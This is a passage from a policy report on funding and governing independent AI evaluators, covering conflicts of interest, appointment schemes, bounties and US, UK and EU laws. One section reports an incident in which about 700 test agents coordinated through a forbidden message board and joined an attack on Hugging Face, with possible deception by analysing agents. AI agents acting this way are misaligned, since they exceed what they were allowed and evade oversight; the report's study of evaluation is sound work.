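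Officials can instead hold back part of the fee. If they withhold 30% of a $2 million fee for a year, the evaluator has $600,000 at risk even if it has no savings. If leniency has a 30% chance of being detected, that would deter leniency worth up to $180,000 to the evaluator.

That falls well short of $1 million, so reducing what an evaluator gains from leniency also matters. If the company has no say in who gets the next contract, the gain might fall from $1 million to, say, $100,000 in side benefits such as consulting work. A 10% chance of detection would then require a penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million. This is the strongest reason to change who appoints evaluators, because the change works even when checks are weak and evaluators can't afford large penalties.

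### Ways to take the choice away from the company

Some arrangements change who chooses the evaluator, and others change who pays. The table shows the problems each one leaves unsolved when a public body uses it without the others.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee independent of the result | The company | The company | The evaluator still wants the next contract |
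| Public brokering | The public body | The company, on terms the public body has negotiated | Officials may have favourites |
| Pooled levy | Anyone | All the companies, through a fund | Companies can still shop if they choose |
| Random assignment | A draw from a list | Anyone | Needs several qualified evaluators |
| Rotation | The company, at fixed intervals | The company | The company can pick a milder successor |
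| Consortium | A joint committee | Its members together | Members may all prefer mild reports |

**Public brokering** means officials arrange the evaluator's contract and access to the model. A company planning to release a model would tell the public body. Officials would choose an evaluator, set the scope and fee, and agree with the company on access and publication. The company would pay the public body, which would pass on the money when the evaluator delivered its report. The evaluator's access would then depend on the public body's agreement with the company instead of the company's goodwill. CAISI already makes voluntary agreements with both companies and evaluators, so it could try this without a new law, although a company could refuse.

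A pooled levy spreads the cost of evaluation across large AI companies. A government might charge each one 0.1% of its annual revenue, which would be $500,000 a year for a company with $500 million in revenue. A fixed formula must set the funding for several years, because companies that could vote on the budget each year could together pressure the evaluators. Anthropic's framework suggests either government funding or a common industry fund.

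Assigning evaluators to companies at random is harder in a small field. Only some evaluators can test for biological risk, so officials would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of work. If a list has only three names, each evaluator will be assigned to the same company repeatedly. Still, a draw would prevent a company from dropping an evaluator over a harsh report. It would also limit the influence of officials who might prefer mild findings, which is a concern because CAISI's staff have been reporting informally to the White House.

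Frequent reassignment would waste time, because evaluators have to learn how each company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing. Two or three years seems reasonable for AI, if the company can't end the assignment early or influence what comes after it.

AI companies could form **a consortium** to hire evaluators jointly. This would save each company from negotiating its own contracts, and rivals would have some reason to insist on strict tests for each other. But they would also share an interest in tests that all of them can pass. The public body could require that no company votes on its own evaluator and that outsiders hold most of the seats. Evaluators could also form a consortium and take on contracts as a group, so that a company could not easily drop the one member that objected.

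The closest match to the Gujarat package would combine a levy, random selection among qualified evaluators, a fee that covers the cost of careful work, and random rechecks. An official who can't get all of these should start with control over appointment, at least for tests that could delay a release, because a levy alone would leave the company free to pick the evaluator it found easiest.

### SB 813's rule on payment

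California's SB 813 uses the mildest of these remedies. It bans basing the pay of independent verification organizations (IVOs) on the results of their assessments. The assessed company can still pay the IVO at market rates, according to the bill text on GovBuddy. The ban does not apply to firms that only design tests.

The ban would stop the crudest deals, such as a bonus for a clean report. New York's attorney general sought something similar in 2008, when credit rating agencies agreed to take payment for their ratings up front. But the company still chooses the IVO, so it can comply with the ban by paying the same fee for every report, then hire a different IVO after a harsh one.

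The phrase "market rates" could also cause problems. In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to pay for an honest audit because factories were paying for a passing result and auditors competed on price. If AI companies come to treat IVO reports the same way, the market rate will reflect the least work an IVO can get away with. California's Government Operations Agency could guard against this in its criteria by asking each IVO to report its fees along with the staff time and computing it used. An unusually cheap assessment would then be a reason to recheck the work.

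The payment rule will come under more strain if the state later makes these audits compulsory, because companies will then have less reason to pick an IVO with a good reputation.

### Regulatory markets

A more ambitious idea is to let licensed private firms do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and government supervises them and can take away their licences.

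This approach is attractive for its speed, because officials who struggle to write technical rules for AI could set a goal and leave the methods to specialists with a commercial reason to improve them. Competition might produce better tests, as it produces better software.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and so has a stake in the idea, describes a related model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Government sets safety outcomes and licensed IVOs verify them, but companies opt in, except that Fathom would make participation compulsory for catastrophic risks. Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part.

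That concession matters because a company that has to buy from someone will be tempted to choose the most lenient licensed firm. Licensing is meant to prevent this, but it works only if government can tell which firms are lenient. For common harms, such as errors in screening job applicants, officials could compare the results of each firm's clients. They would learn very little about catastrophes this way. Suppose one firm's clients face a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and a more lenient firm's clients face 2%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90% for the first group and 82% for the second, so government would usually see no disasters in either group.

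In a regulatory market for catastrophic risks, government would therefore have to judge firms by rechecking their tests, so it would still need officials with technical skill. It would also be safer for government to assign the firms to AI companies. The firms could still compete for a place on the government's list by showing better methods rather than by pleasing the companies.

### Who appoints and who sets the standard in the 2026 proposals

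The main American proposals differ more over who approves the evaluator and who decides what counts as safe than over who picks the evaluator. SB 813 is included for comparison.

| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who approves it | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft | The AI company | CAISI, by licence | Government, for catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's framework | The AI company, with random assignment as an option | A government agency, perhaps by licence or rating | The agency, for evaluators |
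| OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, as Fathom describes it | The AI company | No government licence | CAISI, for audit methods only |
| SB 813 | The AI company, if it wants one | A California state agency | The agency identifies existing standards; IVOs propose their methods |

The House draft would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to retain a licensed IVO. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the IVO would check whether the company follows its published safety framework and whether that framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI could revoke the licence of an IVO that seriously compromised its independence or used obsolete methods. Each IVO would send its audits to CAISI, so officials could compare them and notice an IVO that never finds problems.

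According to the same summary, the draft would provide CAISI with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to IVOs and the largest developers. These fees resemble a pooled levy, but they would support CAISI, and each company would still pay its own IVO. Lawmakers could use the same power to fund the audits and let CAISI assign the auditors. The draft would also protect IVOs from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, which removes one possible penalty for leniency.

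Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) said the draft would probably be hard to get through Congress, and reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

Anthropic's framework goes furthest on appointing evaluators, but its language is tentative. It would require each large developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passing. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the models and publish its own view. To discourage developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, agencies "could" rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. A legislator who copied only the mandatory parts would leave out these protections and let developers, including Anthropic, choose their own evaluators.

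Fathom states that both the House draft and Anthropic would have CAISI set the safety outcomes, but this describes the House draft better than Anthropic's proposal. In its section on independent evaluation, Anthropic asks government to publish standards for evaluators and leaves each evaluator to judge how much risk remains. An agency could later act against a company if the evaluator's judgement was bad enough. Anthropic would therefore give evaluators more say over what is safe than Fathom's comparison suggests, so who appoints them matters more.

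OpenAI would build a national framework on laws in California, New York and Illinois, with CAISI enforcing it. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* lists independent assessment and auditing as parts of the framework. Fathom calls OpenAI's version the weakest because companies would hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. The criticism about the missing licence is fair, but companies would hire their own auditors under the House draft too. Licensing can keep out incompetent or compromised firms, but a company can still look for the most lenient licensed auditor.

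Another problem with asking CAISI to set the method is that the blueprint's audits depend on methods that do not exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*. Until they do, the auditor will have to choose many of the tests, so a company that chooses the auditor will indirectly choose those tests.

Some proposals would let an AI company choose the testers even when someone else judges the results. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would have the attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Either the IVO or the AI company could hire a separate "security vendor" for work such as red teaming, so an IVO could judge a model using tests by a firm that the company hired. A simple fix would be to let the IVO choose the vendor whenever it relies on the vendor's results.

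### What another payer would have to cover

A recent inquiry by METR shows how much an independent payer might need to spend. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behavior. METR was investigating an incident and had not designed the hacking test, but evaluators who study AI agents face the same kind of cost.

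Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, 2026). The investigators had roughly 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read all this themselves, so they had AI agents search and summarise it.

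The computing cost about $67,000 a day. Three people working for six days at an assumed $2,000 a day each would cost $36,000, not counting the time they spent writing elsewhere. A budget that covered only evaluators' salaries would therefore badly underestimate the cost of a project like this. The computing credits equal about 4% of CAISI's yearly funding of $10 million, so 25 such inquiries would use up all of that funding, or a tenth of the $100 million in the House draft.

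Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by the agents doing its analysis. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk but would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. A public body could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, if the model was good enough for the work.

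An evaluator with $400,000 of public money would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation on model access and the terms of the investigation. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast METR could use its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, and switched off safeguards that were blocking the analysis of hacking. It also set the dates under investigation, agreed the list of questions with METR, and could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement.

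METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh experience might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The arrangement did not prevent METR from seriously criticizing OpenAI in the report. But the pressure METR describes came from its need for access, and would remain if someone else paid for the computing.

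A public payer should therefore buy computing and negotiate access in the same agreement. The company could commit in advance to supply a set amount of computing at its normal price, raise limits on request, and lift safeguards for named evaluators under secure conditions. Officials, not the company, would set the scope and rule on disputed redactions. The $400,000 would then be an ordinary expense that a levy could cover, and the evaluator would not have to ask for more from the company it was investigating.

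## Funding better evaluations through grants, bounties and shared tools

Tests of dangerous abilities have few paying customers apart from AI companies, so whether anyone outside those companies builds them often depends on public money. The simplest way to fund tests is by volume, for instance at a fixed price per question, but a test developer could then be paid for 500 questions that measure nothing useful. To get good tests, a public body has to pay for something that weak work lacks, such as results that a second team has reproduced.

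### What triggers payment

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who bears the cost if the test fails | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | An accepted proposal | The public body | What the developer chooses to report |
| Contract with milestones | Acceptance of each agreed piece of work | The public body for accepted pieces, the developer for the rest | A lot, because they inspect unfinished work |
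| Bounty | A finished test that meets published criteria | The developer | How the finished test works, but little about failed attempts |
| Prize | A place among the best entries in a contest | Every entrant who doesn't win | How several approaches compare |

Grants suit research on methods that may not work, because few developers would take that risk with their own money. A contract makes sense when officials can describe the test they want. A bounty is useful when they can recognise a good test but don't know who could build one.

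Developers will want a bounty larger than their costs because they risk not being paid. If a test costs £12,000 to build and has a 40% chance of acceptance, a developer needs a bounty of £30,000 (£12,000 ÷ 0.4) to break even on average. Even then, a small team may be unable to afford the loss if its test is rejected, so a public body that wants newcomers to enter should pay something before acceptance.

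### Britain's bounty and research grants

In November 2024 the AI Security Institute opened a bounty for tests of whether AI agents can work independently, for example by copying themselves across the internet. It also offered to buy or license "scaffolds", software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors. A model with a poor scaffold can look less capable than it is.

Individuals and organisations first submitted a design, which a member of the institute's technical staff reviewed. Those whose designs passed received £2,000 for computing and built the test to the institute's standard, with feedback along the way. The institute expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task. It also promised to tell applicants as early as it could how likely they were to be paid, which reduced their risk.

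The institute extended the deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected, and required finished work by 15 March 2025. There seems to be no public record of how many tests it accepted or how much it paid, so outsiders can't judge whether the bounty was good value. Paying by the hour would also work less well now that AI agents can write much of the code.

The institute's Challenge Fund offers larger grants, of up to £200,000 per project, for research on AI safety and security. It pays before the project is complete. According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, the institute shortlists applicants within four weeks, gives them about two weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor from its staff, and decides within another four weeks. Officials learn more from this collaboration than from an ordinary grant, but someone other than the sponsor should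 make the decision, because the sponsor helped write the proposal.

Two other programmes fund broader research on AI risks rather than evaluations specifically. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks. The institute's Alignment Project gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects on making AI systems act as people intend. Some of this research may lead to better tests, but the totals are a poor measure of how much Britain spends on building them.

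### The AI Assurance Innovation Fund

The British government announced the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund is meant to support research, pilots and prototypes for checking AI systems, especially highly capable ones. ICAEW reported that the first round of applications would open in spring 2026.

Before spring, the government committed almost the same sum to a single organisation. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a notice from the science department, records a £10.5 million contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. The department awarded it without competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative. The contract pays for a centre that will research evaluation methods and help companies develop and validate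 new tools.

Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement in government-backed AI assurance*, calls the centre a "central pillar" of the fund. If the contract comes out of the £11 million, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. The department does not say in its notice whether it does. In July the OECD still described the whole £11 million as money to be issued and named no recipients.

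A measurement laboratory is well suited to work that small firms can't do alone, such as validating each other's tests. But officials had no competing bids to compare with NPL's. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030, so the centre had completed eight months of the programme by December 2026.

### Innovate UK's benchmark grants

*Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, from the UK government's innovation agency, Innovate UK, sets stricter conditions on what developers must deliver. The agency offered at least £4.5 million in 2026 for benchmarks in health and advanced materials. Each project must cost £500,000–750,000 and last six to twelve months. A business or a research and technology organisation must lead, and at least one small or medium-sized firm must take part. Universities can join but not lead. The agency pays up to 70% of a small firm's costs and up to 50% of a large one's.

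Winners must deliver an open set of tasks, an evaluation method, documentation and a complete "harness" (the software that runs the test), all in a form that third parties can use. They must also name a baseline and set numerical targets for validation. These are good conditions for any public grant because officials can check whether they are met without relying on the developer's own assessment.

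Two other conditions would work badly for tests of dangerous abilities. Applicants must show a market for their product, and no company will pay much for proof that its model helps with weapons. The benchmark data must also be openly accessible, which would let AI companies train on them.

Innovate UK warned applicants that they might have only a 10% chance of success. If each bid took one person three weeks to prepare, applicants would do 30 weeks of work for every project funded. A first round that asked for only two pages would waste less of their time. Innovate UK planned to notify applicants in June and have projects start by September 2026, so the benchmarks are not due until 2027.

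### The EU AI Office's tender

The EU has bought evaluations for its own use. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the AI Office's tender at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by a procurement adviser, gives the amount for each:

- cyberattacks: €2 million
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: €1.8 million
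- loss of control over AI: €1.8 million
- harmful manipulation: €1.2 million
- wider social risks, such as discrimination: €1.2 million
- software for testing AI agents: €1.08 million.

For the first five, the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks contractors to hold workshops on how harm might occur and to set thresholds for concern. They then build new evaluations that stay private to the Commission, adapt existing public ones, and write a standard procedure and report template. The Commission can also order uplift studies and other complex tests as needed. Because officials take part in the workshops, they should understand the tests better than if they had only bought them finished.

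The adviser warned in 2025 that such tenders usually went to the same consultancies, which knew the paperwork but not the subject. He thought organisations with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, and every bidder would need at least one significant past project. He sells help with bids, so he has an interest in making them sound difficult.

Specialists won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) will adapt its existing Virology Capabilities Test, build new biological tests and measure how human experts do on them. The lot on social risks went to Technopolis Group and its collaborators. Technopolis is a consultancy that had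 helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice.

A budget of €1.8 million over three years gives six organisations €600,000 a year to share. METR used about $400,000 of computing in its six-day inquiry at OpenAI, so one investigation on that scale could take much of a year's budget if the contractors had to pay for the computing.

FAR.AI and SecureBio announced their selection in February 2026, so the work was less than a year old by December. Keeping the tests private protects them from leaks, but outsiders may never be able to judge them. The Commission could publish how many tests it has accepted, rejected and had someone rerun.

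### American programmes

DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, is the clearest result of US public support for an outside developer. SecureBio mentions an earlier CAISI award for biological evaluations but gives no amount.

Gray Swan (2025) announced that CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, would also help the British institute judge a public contest to make AI agents misbehave. Contests like this find many weaknesses quickly, but someone still has to turn the successful attacks into a test that others can repeat.

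### Inspect and other shared software

Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software, divides a test into three parts. A dataset holds the tasks, a "solver" gives them to the model and manages its attempts, and a "scorer" grades the results. Because the parts are separate, a virologist can write tasks and grading rules without building software to connect to each company's models. Officials can usually test another model later by changing one setting and running the same files again.

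The AI Security Institute has also released tests that developers can copy and adapt. It published dozens of them as Inspect Evals in November 2024, and released more of the software behind its own evaluations in June 2026. Newcomers can start from a working example, which saves time that their grants would otherwise pay for.

Shared files also make reruns easier to interpret, because they show the kind of settings that lowered Singapore's mathematics score in the first joint test. However, a faulty scorer in a popular shared test will give everyone who uses it the same wrong result.

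A public body can make a common format a condition of funding, as the British institute did when it asked for scaffolds that worked in Inspect. The EU is buying its own software for testing agents. If a test written for one system won't run on the other, small developers will have to build it twice, so the institute and the EU should agree on a way to convert tests.

### Access to models and computing credits

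Some tests also require deeper access to a model than ordinary customers get. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments support "research APIs", connections that give approved researchers this access. Evaluation developers could also work on the AI company's own servers, or use privacy technology that lets them run a test without seeing the company's secrets.

A public body could negotiate one access agreement with each AI company and add its grant recipients to it. A university group would then not have to negotiate separately with five companies. Officials should settle these agreements before they award grants, because a team that waits six months for access still has to pay its staff.

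Computing credits help developers who have the expertise but can't afford to run their tests repeatedly. If each attempt at a task costs £1, the £2,000 that the British institute gave bounty applicants would pay for ten attempts at each of 20 tasks on ten models. If long agent tasks cost £20 per attempt, the same sum would cover only 100 attempts, or five at each of the 20 tasks on one model. The amount of credit should therefore depend on the kind of test. For early work, a public computer running downloadable models may be enough.

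### A bounty with three payments

Suppose a public body wants a test of whether AI agents can break into the computers of a simulated small business. It asks for 40 short tasks in Inspect and announces three payments. The sums are illustrative, and a test that needs rarer experts would cost more.

| Stage | Payment per developer | Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | £3,000 | Officials accept the risk model and three sample tasks | Good small teams can't afford to enter, or build a test of the wrong thing |
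| Working test | £20,000 | All 40 tasks run, the records are complete, and a strong model does better than a weak one | A promising plan never becomes a test |
| Independent rerun | £25,000 | Another team gets a matching score from the submitted files alone | The test works only in its developer's hands |

Officials pay for ten proposals and invite the best five teams to continue, giving each £5,000 in computing credits. Four teams finish a working test. The public body pays £10,000 to rerun each one, and three pass. The total cost is £250,000, or about £83,000 for each successful test. A successful developer receives £48,000 in cash, just over half of which depends on passing the rerun.

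The announcement should define how close the two teams' scores must be to count as matching. If both teams give the model five attempts at each task, each score is based on 200 attempts. Random variation is largest when the model succeeds half the time on every task. The standard error of each score is then √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between them is about 5 points. If scores within 10 points of each other count as matching, a sound test would fail by chance no more than about one time in twenty, assuming the attempts are independent.

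Officials should choose the team that reruns the evaluation and pay it the same whether or not its scores match the developer's. If the scores differ, the developer should see the logs and have one chance to correct unclear instructions. Matching scores do not show that the tasks measure the right ability, so officials should also regrade some answers and try hidden tasks before making the last payment.

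### Whether funders steer the field

Public funders influence what researchers study by choosing which topics to fund. The British bounty covered autonomous agents, Innovate UK chose health and materials, and the EU listed five kinds of risk. If officials have overlooked a danger, these programmes may draw experts away from it. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that governments can discourage other experiments by signalling too confidently which tests they expect.

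Public funding is meant to steer evaluation work to some extent, since an agency needs tests that inform the decisions it has to make. The agency can still reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for work on risks that applicants identify themselves. People from outside the agency should help select those projects, or officials will tend to choose the ones closest to their existing priorities.

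### Whether developers come to depend on government

A developer that relies on public grants may hesitate to embarrass the government that funds it. Governments also have their own interests in AI. According to NPL, when the government announced NPL's centre in January 2026, Britain's AI minister said the centre would help speed up the adoption of AI, which alarming test results could slow. Grant funding can also end suddenly. Innovate UK's terms let it withdraw an award without notice if the government drops the programme.

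Public funding sometimes includes company money too. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to a government announcement reproduced by Granted AI. That project funds alignment research, but under a similar arrangement for evaluations, AI companies would help pay for their own tests.

Having several funders is a developer's best protection against pressure from any one of them. SecureBio has had awards from CAISI, the EU and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists support. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists both SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, so two members of the EU's team have taken money that came partly from the industry. They should disclose this, but a developer with three sources of income can more easily withstand losing one. A public body can help by committing money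 for several years and guaranteeing in the grant agreement that developers may publish unwelcome findings.

### Whether bounties favour quick tests

The complaint about quick tests applies to the British bounty. At its advertised rates, £3,000 paid for 15 to 30 hours of work and £15,000 for 75 to 150, and its announcement promised nothing for keeping a test up to date. A developer already paid in full has little reason to replace leaked questions or repair the software when a new model breaks it. Contracts like the EU's are better suited to maintaining tests, because they last three years and include regular briefings on new models.

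A bounty can also pay for upkeep. In the example, £5,000 a year for each of the three successful tests would add £30,000 over two years, or 12% of the original cost. Officials would pay it only if the test still ran on current models and the developer had replaced any leaked tasks. They should stop paying once nearly every new model passes, and put the money towards a harder test.

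## Using mandates, legal protection and liability

Grants and bounties support tests that few customers would buy. A law can create customers by requiring AI companies to have their models or safety practices checked. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports interest in such mandates in California and dozens of countries. But the law also determines what a company gets for passing, which affects how good a test the company wants.

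### How a legal reward changes the test a company buys

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's model has a hidden flaw that would cost the company $200 million in damages. A rigorous evaluation would find the flaw 80% of the time, and an easy one 20% of the time. The company can fix any flaw the evaluation finds. After a rigorous evaluation, its expected damages are 0.05 × 0.2 × $200 million, or $2 million. After an easy one, they are $8 million. The rigorous evaluation is therefore worth $6 million more to the company, which will buy it if the extra cost is $3 million.

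If a legislature cuts damages by 75% for any company that passed an evaluation, expected damages fall to $0.5 million with the rigorous evaluation and $2 million with the easy one. The rigorous evaluation then saves the company only $1.5 million, less than its extra price, so the company buys the easy one. The chance that the model has a flaw nobody found rises from 1% to 4%. With full protection from damages, the company would have no financial reason to pay extra for rigour.

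A mandate without legal protection has a weaker effect. Companies that already wanted a rigorous evaluation still have their reasons. Companies that would have bought nothing will look for the cheapest evaluation the law accepts, and may prefer one that is unlikely to delay a release. American laws and bills give evaluations very different legal weight:

| Legal effect | Example | What the company needs |
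|---|---|---|
| It must describe its use of outsiders | New York's RAISE Act | An accurate description |
| It must have an audit | Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor's signed report |
| An audit counts as evidence in court | California's SB 813, final version | An audit that stands up to questioning |
| A certificate creates a presumption in its favour | SB 813, early draft | The certificate |
| Officials can suspend a model | California's proposed ASSURE Act | Findings that give officials no reason to act |

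### New York's duty to describe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety plan. The plan must describe in detail how the company uses third parties to assess the potential for catastrophe, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement starts in January 2027, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximums were ten times as high before the 2026 amendment.

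The duty falls on AI companies, not on the people who design or run evaluations. A company whose plan gives outsiders a very small role could still comply. But if the plan says an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, the company must keep that promise. The state is also creating an office that can issue rules, and the office could use that power to ask companies to name whoever designed each test.

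Negotiators removed an audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act after heavy industry lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois kept its audit requirement. SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

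The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, sets these rules for the audit:

| Subject | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | Nobody approves the auditor in advance |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | The law does not define "financial interest" |
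| Access | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company published | The company may restrict notes and copies, or insist on review at its offices |
| Report | The auditor assesses compliance and internal controls, explains the method, and lists staff and their conflicts | The auditor need not judge whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Publication | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and sends the redacted report to the state | The company makes the redactions |
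| Retention | The company keeps the unredacted report while a model is deployed and for five more years | Officials have no explicit right to read it |

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out the gap in the last row, which is that a company may give officials the redacted version of an audit report when they ask for it. An official who wants to know why an auditor was satisfied may find that the company has removed the explanation as a trade secret. The law exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests when officials hold them, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

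The Act also limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the company's safety framework, its public reports on new models and the truth of its statements about risk. The audit doesn't cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Some summaries suggest a broader audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as covering the company's obligations under the whole Act.

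SB 315 regulates compliance auditors directly and test designers only indirectly. A company must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the company promises there that an outside firm will test its model's hacking ability, the auditor can check that the firm ran the test and that the company acted on the result. The law does not require the auditor to check whether the test measures hacking ability, so a company could rely on a faulty test and still pass the audit.

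The company can also make its audit easier by promising less. The NYU centre quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can hardly break. SB 315 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Auditors could at least list the commitments that were too vague to check, which would show when a framework is full of them.

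The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for skipping its first audit is less than a day's revenue. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

### Who would do the Illinois audits

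Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315 as premature, because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. In the newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) praise the law but also write that it "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms can check a company against its own written controls and can hire technical experts, but they still have to add expertise in advanced models to their auditing methods. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. Both columnists co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if the profession they want were created.

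The law forbids auditors from having financial interests in the company, but allows payment for services. The claim that it also forbids research ties is too strong. An evaluator that had done unpaid research with a company could probably audit it, though a court might have to decide whether a large gift of computing credits counts as a financial interest.

The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task. The second point is stronger. An accounting firm could trace decisions and records while a specialist evaluator examines the technical claims. The audit would be much harder if the law required auditors to declare a model safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want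 are still notoriously difficult to build.

The historical evidence for the columnists' argument is mixed. They cite the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 as an example of Congress building a profession. Accountants already existed, but the laws greatly increased demand for their work, and the profession largely regulated itself until 2002. A mandate can come before mature oversight, but in this case many years of weak oversight followed. Farley and Lansang (2025), who draw lessons for AI from financial auditing, want government to require audits and to oversee the auditors and the standards they follow.

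Illinois could narrow the gap before 2028. The NYU centre suggests the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The guidance could ask auditors to name who designed each test the company relied on and say whether anyone had verified the test. Levi and colleagues advise companies to consider a trial audit, which would also give auditors practice before their findings have legal consequences.

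A federal law could replace much of this. SB 315 lets a company comply by following a federal law that the state agency has designated, but only if that law requires substantially equivalent independent audits. Congress could also override state laws.

### California's proposed ASSURE Act

California's AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would give evaluators' findings more serious consequences. According to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, companies would have to assess their most advanced models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

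The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A worrying finding could then cost a company far more than an Illinois fine, giving the company a much stronger reason to want mild findings. Having the state assign evaluators is a sensible response, since the company could not choose a lenient one. But the company would still control much of what the evaluator sees, and it could influence the findings if the evaluator relies on tests the company designed.

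In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it, so its details may change. Newsweek reports that a federal discussion draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years, which could prevent some of these requirements from taking effect. Under a companion bill, SB 27, companies would report each month how they divide computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and an independent outsider would verify the reports.

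### What happened with New York City's hiring audits

New York City already mandates audits of some AI tools. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

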